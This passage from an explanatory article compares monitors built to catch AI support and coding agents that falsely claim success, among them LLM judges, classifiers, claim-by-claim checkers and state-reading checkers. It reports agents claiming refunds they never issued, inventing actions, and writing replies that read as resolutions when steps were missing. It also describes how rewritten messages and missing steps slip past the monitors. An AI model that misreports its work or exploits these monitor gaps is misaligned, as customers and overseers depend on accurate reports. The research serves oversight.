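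Flagging 10% of those 200 runs means flagging 20, so even a perfect judge could have found only 20 of the 95 false claims. The actual judge did badly, finding about 12 when random flagging would have found nine or ten. But its recall could not have exceeded 21%, while the classifier's could have reached 100%.

The table shows estimates of what each monitor would find in the same 1,000 runs. These estimates assume that the scores of true and false claims follow normal distributions with equal spread, which is a simplification.

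| Monitor | AUROC | False claims found by flagging 100 runs, of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Random flagging | 0.50 | 7 |
| Best judge | 0.64 | 14 |
| Classifier, new domain | 0.69 | 18 |
| Classifier, new tasks in a known domain | 0.83 | 32 |
| Classifier, tasks like those in its training data | 0.94 | 50 |

The last row matches the published recall, which suggests that the 72% comes from the random split. On new tasks, the classifier would find a little more than twice as many false claims as the judge. It also takes about a millisecond per run, while the judge takes four seconds, though a four-second delay rarely matters when the check runs after the conversation has ended.

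### New domains and rewritten messages

Most of the classifier's advantage disappears in a new domain. Advani tested the simple word counter on airline and retail runs, each time without training it on any runs from that domain. Its average AUROC was 0.69 because it had learned the vocabulary of particular businesses. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the average to 0.83, but the same examples lowered the decision-tree version's score to 0.54. A company would have to check a few hundred runs against its own records before it could rely on such a classifier, while a judge needs no labelled examples.

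Agents might also change how they write. Advani took 50 honest failures and had GPT-4o rewrite the last message as a confident report of success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. For example, "I'm unable to process this refund" became "Your refund has been processed and approved successfully." All 50 rewritten runs were false successes, since the agent now claimed a success it had not achieved, but the classifier changed its verdict to false success in only 10. Advani counts those 10 changes as a weakness, but they were correct, and the classifier's error was missing the other 40.

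GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 such runs. If the changes were from "not completed" to "completed", the new wording caused wrong verdicts in about a quarter of the runs, and it may have affected these models less than the classifier.

### Checking the steps and checking the reply

A judge that reads only the customer's request and the agent's reply cannot detect a fault that leaves the reply unchanged. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured this by writing correct runs of a simulated support desk and then adding one fault to each copy, such as a refund issued without an eligibility check, so that every faulty run has a matching correct run.

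A judge that saw only the request and reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faults that did not affect the reply, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the matching fault-free runs just as often, so it was not detecting the faults. High recall alone does not show that a monitor works. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, had a recall of 99% when told to check every step, but it also flagged every fault-free run.

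Qwen2.5 14B did much better when it was given every step and prompted to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. In some of the runs with faults, the agent had refunded one amount but gave another in its reply.

The same judge was poor at catching the error studied here. In 50 runs, Mohammadi added an invented statement to the reply, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no subscription appeared in the record. The judge missed 41 of the 50 statements. In 11 of those misses, it mentioned the invented statement but accepted it. Eight of the nine it caught used the same wording, an apology with a voucher. A majority vote of three answers did not help, because the answers mostly shared the same misses.

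Mohammadi also had the model run the support desk itself. A program found faults in 13 of 60 runs, and the step-checking judge missed seven of them. In all seven, the agent had looked up the order, stopped, and written a reply that read as a resolution. The judge had access to every call but didn't flag that the call needed to support the reply was missing.

These are small, older models, and the invented statements used only four sentences. But the experiment suggests that a judge has to start from the agent's claims and look for evidence of each, because checking the steps one by one will not reveal a missing step.

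### A newer judge that checks each claim

Yang and colleagues tested this approach with GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model than any of Advani's judges. Their FaithDetector splits a coding agent's report into separate claims and compares each with the earlier trajectory. Its instructions draw on the kinds of error the researchers had found in real sessions, such as crediting a result to the wrong version of a program. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether the report contained any unfaithful claims.

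The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Method | Unfaithful claims caught, of 484 | False alarms, among 1,872 faithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| One-line question | 289 (60%) | 78 |
| Claim-by-claim check | 421 (87%) | 42 |

The model and the evidence were the same, so the difference came from the procedure. In one report, an agent claimed that a list had "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. The claim-by-claim check found this error, which the one-line question had missed.

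For a judge that answers only yes or no, AUROC is the average of the share of unfaithful claims it flags and the share of faithful claims it accepts. The one-line question scores about 0.78 and the claim-by-claim check about 0.92, both well above the 0.64 of Advani's best judge. Newer models may be better at this, but the tests differ too much to be sure. Coding logs often contain the evidence in full, and Yang and colleagues' human annotators used those logs to decide which claims were faithful.

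The researchers left out claims they could not confirm or refute from the records, so the test does not show what happens when the log looks normal but the effect is missing, as it would be if a payment system acknowledged a refund and later dropped it. The check can also be too strict. It flagged a claim that installing a package had created a certain file, because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. The installation had succeeded, and it normally creates that file.

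### Monitors that read the state

A monitor can avoid this gap by looking at the state itself. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps by having the same model judge runs with and without access to the result. The benchmark has 516 trajectories from web searches, file systems, databases and office documents. For most tasks outside web search, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to recreate its final environment, then let the judge inspect it with tools.

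The researchers scored judges by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. Access to tools and the environment raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 64.5 to 77.3 and GPT-5-mini's from 59.0 to 72.4. These gains are less impressive than they look, because a judge that always answered "success" would score 67 when half the runs are successes.

The benefit of tools also varied by task. GPT-5-mini gained 31 points on presentations but only 2 on database tasks, which are the closest match to a refund. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 25 points on presentations and 6 on databases. The choice of model mattered too. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 from the text alone, which was higher than GPT-5-mini's score with tools.

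Bai and colleagues' robot study suggests the same. A fresh copy of GPT-6 Astra recognised most false claims from the final camera images, though the test doesn't isolate how much seeing the final state helped. Together with Advani's results, these studies suggest that evidence of the outcome helps most judges, but that a judge can still fail to use it.

Software can also give the recorded state priority over the agent's account. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) had a coding agent write a checking program for each task before any run took place. For tau2-bench, the program receives the conversation and copies of the database from before and after the run. If the database can settle a question, the program must use the database, whatever the agent wrote.

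On 58 tau2-bench tasks, mostly in banking, the programs' verdicts agreed well with the benchmark's own (a kappa of 0.79, counting missing verdicts as errors). Some of the test runs were real runs with the last database change removed. In one case, a checker written without the Veritas instructions accepted a run because the customer had given a date of birth in the conversation. The database showed no identity check, and the Veritas checker rejected the run.

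Access to the state was not enough. Seven other coding tools, using the same model, wrote checkers for the same evidence, and their agreement on tau2-bench ranged from 0.16 to 0.73. The agent that wrote the Veritas checkers also saw the benchmark author's statement of what each task was meant to test, which a company's monitor would not have. The Veritas checkers' most common mistake was rejecting correct work, which would send reviewers to customers whose refunds had arrived.

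Zhang and colleagues' programs judge the whole task, while FaithDetector judges each claim but reads only the record. A monitor for refunds could combine the two methods by turning the agent's sentence "refund of $686 processed to your card" into a postcondition and looking for that refund in the payment record. If it waited an hour, most late updates would have arrived, so it would return fewer "unknown" results than a check by the agent during the conversation. But the customer would have had the wrong message for an hour, and somebody else might have changed the booking in the meantime.

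Checking the payment record for all 1,000 runs would cost $30 at the three cents per read assumed earlier. This check could find the 20 or so false claims that flagging 100 runs misses, without anyone opening the correct runs. It would work only when the claimed result would be recorded in a database. To check a claim like "I have reviewed every file", the monitor needs the agent's tool calls.
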